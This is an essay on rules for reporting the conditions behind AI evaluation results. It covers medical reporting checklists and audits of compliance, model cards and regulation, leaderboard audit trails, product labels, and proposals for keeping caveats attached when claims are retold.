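Reporting rules exist for nearly every step between a test and a decision. Journals have checklists for papers, developers publish reports on their models, and regulators police product labels and advertisements. A rule can put a condition on record, so that a determined reader can find it, or it can make the condition hard to drop when somebody repeats the claim. Recording has to come first, because nobody can pass on a condition that nobody wrote down, but most existing rules do only that.

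### Checklists for papers

Many of the checklists descend from CONSORT, a 1996 list of what researchers should report about a randomised trial. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues extended it to AI in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). Under their version, CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they tested, what data went into it and how people used its output. Other checklists cover other kinds of study.

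| Checklist | Studies it covers |
|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of AI in medical care |
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict a patient's risk of disease |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models in medicine |
| STARD-AI | The accuracy of AI in diagnosis |
| REFORMS | Any science that uses machine learning |
| VERSIO-AI (proposed) | Tests of a named language model on an applied task |

Researchers fill in a reporting checklist, and editors and reviewers decide whether to require it. Gringras and Salahshoor proposed the VERSIO-AI checklist for a very common kind of study that is outside the scope of other checklists, in which researchers give a publicly available chatbot exam questions or descriptions of patients. The five established checklists don't cover all the settings that affect a language model's score. VERSIO-AI has 13 items, including the model's exact identifier, the test dates,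 the comparator, the reasoning mode, the tools, the harness and the number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

Medicine already has a shorter reporting checklist for studies of large language models, MI-CLEAR-LLM. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 papers against it, all from the top tenth of journals in their specialty.

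| What the paper reports | Share of 159 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Version | 96.9% |
| Date of the test | 50.9% |
| Exact wording of the prompt | 49.1% |
| How the researchers handled randomness in the answers | 15.1% |
| Whether they had used any test data to train the model or tune the prompt | 13.2% |
| Whether the model had web access | 6.3% |

The figure for prompts is based on a lenient standard, because Ko and colleagues credited any paper that gave at least one element of the exact wording. In 84% of the papers, readers can't tell how many attempts the model got, although the number of attempts alone can raise a score from 30% to 83%. The papers appeared between November 2022 and June 2024, before the checklist was available, so the audit can't show whether researchers follow it, but it is a baseline for later comparisons.

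*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) compared 65 trials with CONSORT-AI's requirements and found that the median trial met 90% of them. Many of the researchers might have reported these items without the checklist, since only ten trials mentioned using it and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. The algorithm's version was among the items the trials most often left out.

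*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found a similar weakness. Among PubMed records that named a family of models, the share with enough detail to identify the system rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. Part of this rise may come from more specific model names, such as "GPT-4o" rather than "ChatGPT". Among the 58 randomised trials, the share was only 50%, lower than for preprints, although trials have the oldest and best-known checklist. PubMed records often contain only the abstract, so some of these trials may identify the model in the full paper. Still, a trial can meet 90% of a checklist and leave out the one item a hospital needs to identify the product tested.

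### Reports on new models

Developers describe new models in model cards or longer system cards. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) point out that a card can fully describe what a developer tested but include little about how. They also find the cards so dense that outsiders struggle to work out a model's limits.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how these reports describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, but they don't have to. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4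 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on the test setup because none listed in detail the settings and aids the testers had used to get the model's best performance. The reports came out before the standard, so they too are only a baseline.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report with each new model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and, for the largest companies, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the prompt or harness used to produce a benchmark score. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their test results for regulators, but not to publish them. Providers must also explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build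 on it.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, come closer to keeping a performance figure with its conditions. The instructions for such a system must state its accuracy, the metric used, the circumstances that could change that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. However, the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

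Voluntary disclosure by AI companies can rise and fall quickly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when companies prepared reports for the index and disclosed new information in them. Gringras and Salahshoor note that it then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. That edition used revised indicators and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the same companies did not necessarily disclose 18 points less. The index also covers topics such as training data and labour, so a company's score can fall even if it reports its tests as well as before.

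### An audit trail for leaderboards

A leaderboard's operator could refuse to list a score submitted without its conditions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a stricter norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the operator did to keep the answers out of training data. If some tasks are more reliable than the rest, the leaderboard would also report a score for those alone. Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on its own coding test without describing the test's contents or how anyone had checked them.

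The second score can matter a great deal. After OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation because its audit had found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. By then the top model had scored 80.3% on those public tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones, perhaps because it had memorized the answers or the tests were too lenient. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% (if it passed all the broken ones) to 100%. Outsiders can't work out the actual figure, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

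*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes running benchmarks like school exams. In the proposed system, PeerBench, every model would face secret questions in the same sealed environment. The system would log and sign every input and output, and publish scores by subject instead of a single headline number. This would prevent a company from comparing its own best setup with a rival's default, but it wouldn't settle which setup is right. An exam with only one environment would have reported only one of GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

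Both are proposals, and PeerBench exists only as a prototype. Some leaderboards already report part of the setup. Artificial Analysis, for example, puts the effort setting in a model's title.

### Product labels and advertisements

American hospitals have a labelling rule for predictive software, but it expires this month. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, any certified system that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. These facts include who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, how its developers validated it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A hospital considering an alert like Epic's could use them to check whether the patients the alert was tested on resembled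 its own.

In October 2026 ONC issued a final rule that ends the model card requirement on 28 December. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce developers' burden and increase competition. In a letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model cards to a nutrition label and wrote that ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule dropped 14, but still ended the model card requirement.

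One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. That is good evidence that recording a condition doesn't by itself bring it to clinicians' attention. It is a weaker reason to abolish the record, because some public comments pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

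Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, and again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

In the United States, advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception adds that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. Few other rules address where in a document the caveat appears. Microsoft's post on its diagnosis test put the main limits near the end, where the Commission would expect many readers to miss them, though this does not necessarily make the post deceptive under the Commission's standard.

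The Commission's order against Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, shows how a rule can keep a condition attached. Workado could lawfully claim "98% accurate on academic writing" if it had the evidence, so a company in this position can keep using an impressive number only if it also states the condition. But the Commission acted after customers had bought the tool, and the order binds only Workado.

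### Making a condition survive retelling

A condition is most likely to survive if it is in the words that people copy. Two of the medical checklists require this to some extent. Under CONSORT-AI, the title or abstract should say what kind of model the researchers tested and what it was for. Under TRIPOD+AI, the title should name the target population and the outcome that the model predicts. Under that rule, the title of the paper on DeepMind's kidney model might have mentioned veterans, whom even the abstract left out.

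A product's name can also carry a condition. People could easily drop the word in brackets from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but "Tesla Assisted Driving" is harder to shorten without losing the indication that a human is driving.

The simplest way to report a benchmark score with its conditions is to write the setup beside the number. Gringras and Salahshoor, for example, cite Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and note that it is an average over 25 trials, with the maximum reasoning setting and one attempt per task. These details fit on one line of a table, but they omit the harness, and readers could not learn about the benchmark's faulty tests from any description of the setup.

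MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf tests of computing speed, sets rules for quoting results. Companies that quote an MLPerf result should name the benchmark version and give an entry number, which readers can use to look up the setup. MLCommons relies on its trademark to enforce these rules, so it has some power over companies that only repeat a score. The makers of language model benchmarks could do the same, although such rules would be hard to enforce against journalists.

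*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes storing claims in a form that includes their limits. Each claim has four fields: the hypothesis, the strength of the assertion, the boundary within which it holds, and its status, such as possible or demonstrated. Li also pairs each claim with a "non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence doesn't support. For Workado's detector, the boundary would be academic writing, and the non-claim would be that the tool works on marketing copy.

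Hollek and colleagues apply a similar idea before the test begins. Their method requires testers to declare who will use the system, in what setting, and what they will leave out. The testers then break each requirement into criteria they can check against a single answer. For a chatbot that gives advice during a measles outbreak, one criterion is that it asks about a person's vaccination status instead of assuming it. Experts give more weight to criteria when failing them would do more harm, and the final report includes the share of the weighted criteria that the test covered. The method would expose a company that claimed to have the fewest hallucinations in "patient care" when it had mostly tested questions about medical records.

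Software can check such a record automatically, and a chatbot asked to summarise the result could retrieve the conditions along with the score. A person writing a headline will probably never open the record. Storing claims this way therefore seems most useful where software handles the claim at each step, but nobody has yet measured whether it helps there.

The best real-world evidence for this second kind of rule is the universities' agreement to mention animals in relevant press releases, which probably reduced exaggerated claims about humans. Like the edits in the press release trial, the agreement concerned short statements in the text that journalists use.

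### A sentence for other people to quote

A journal or press office could therefore require researchers to supply one sentence that states the result with its material conditions, and ask others to quote it whole. For Microsoft's second test of its diagnosis system, the sentence might be:

> In a simulation using unusually hard cases from a medical journal, Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general doctors working alone with reference books.

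The sentence leaves out the number of cases, the date and the underlying model, GPT-5. Those belong in the paper and the press release, but few newspaper readers would draw a different conclusion from knowing them. It keeps the words "simulation", "unusually hard", "general" and "alone" because, if any one were missing, a reader could reasonably expect more from the system than the test supports. For comparison, it uses the doctors who had reference books, since their conditions were closer to how doctors work than those of the doctors without books, who scored 22%.

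Word order also matters. The conditions on the cases come before the 83%, so a writer who copies the sentence from the beginning has to include them to reach the number. A single adjective gives the type of doctor used for comparison. A writer could still drop it, as Microsoft did in its first announcement, but cutting one word saves little space.

A hospital would need a different sentence, because its own patients matter more to it than medical puzzles. For an emergency department, the relevant result is 80% against 47% on simulated cases of patients whom doctors later admitted. Writers could supply both sentences and add to either one Li's caveat that the test did not show whether real patients would fare better.

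Nobody has tested whether a sentence like this stays intact when it is retold. In an experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, summaries that reused an abstract's key phrases kept its meaning better than paraphrases did, which gives some reason for optimism. An easy test would be to start a chain of summaries from the sentence.

### Why a good rule can still fail

Researchers can complete a checklist and still write a misleading abstract. To prevent this, Gringras and Salahshoor propose that editors reject any paper that fails one of three core items: the exact version of the model, its reasoning mode if it has one, and a claim that fits the kind of model tested. A paper that presents a small, cheap model's result as the state of the art would fail the third. But the rule in the separate specification and the journal template covers only the version and the date. A journal that followed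 the template could accept a paper that reports both correctly but says "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in its abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules.

Writing down conditions usually takes little work. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three core items need about two sentences in the methods section. The headline of Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the estimated savings from ONC's whole rule. The rule also removes or revises many requirements unrelated to AI, so the figure doesn't show what the model cards cost.

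Checking compliance takes more work, because someone has to read each paper and notice what is missing. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this for 150 published trials and found that they could not reliably detect omissions. Those models are at least a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what an editor could automate today. A journal could also limit the work by checking only a few material conditions.

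Rules also go out of date. CONSORT-AI appeared in 2020, before chatbots had reasoning modes, and OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five months. Researchers have responded with more checklists, including *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which covers only the summarising of medical text. A study of a chatbot that summarises radiology reports could now fall under several lists, and its authors might reasonably ignore most of them. A general rule, such as "report any setting that would change the conclusion", would last longer than a list of settings. But an editor can check in seconds whether a paper states the reasoning mode, while it takes an expert to judge whether the paper reports every setting that matters. A short list, revised every year and ending with the general rule, is probably the better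 compromise.

The hardest problem is that reporting rules don't bind most of the people who repeat a claim. A journal can reject a paper but not a newspaper's account of it, and the order against Workado doesn't apply to a blogger who still quotes the 98%. Better records still help, because critics can use them to show what a retelling left out. They could use the mileage reports that two senators want from carmakers in this way. But a correction usually arrives late and reaches fewer people than the original claim, as METR found when it updated its study of programmers. A rule for the original author can influence later writers only through the text they start from, so requiring authors to state a condition is most useful in the title, the abstract's conclusion and the first lines of a press release.
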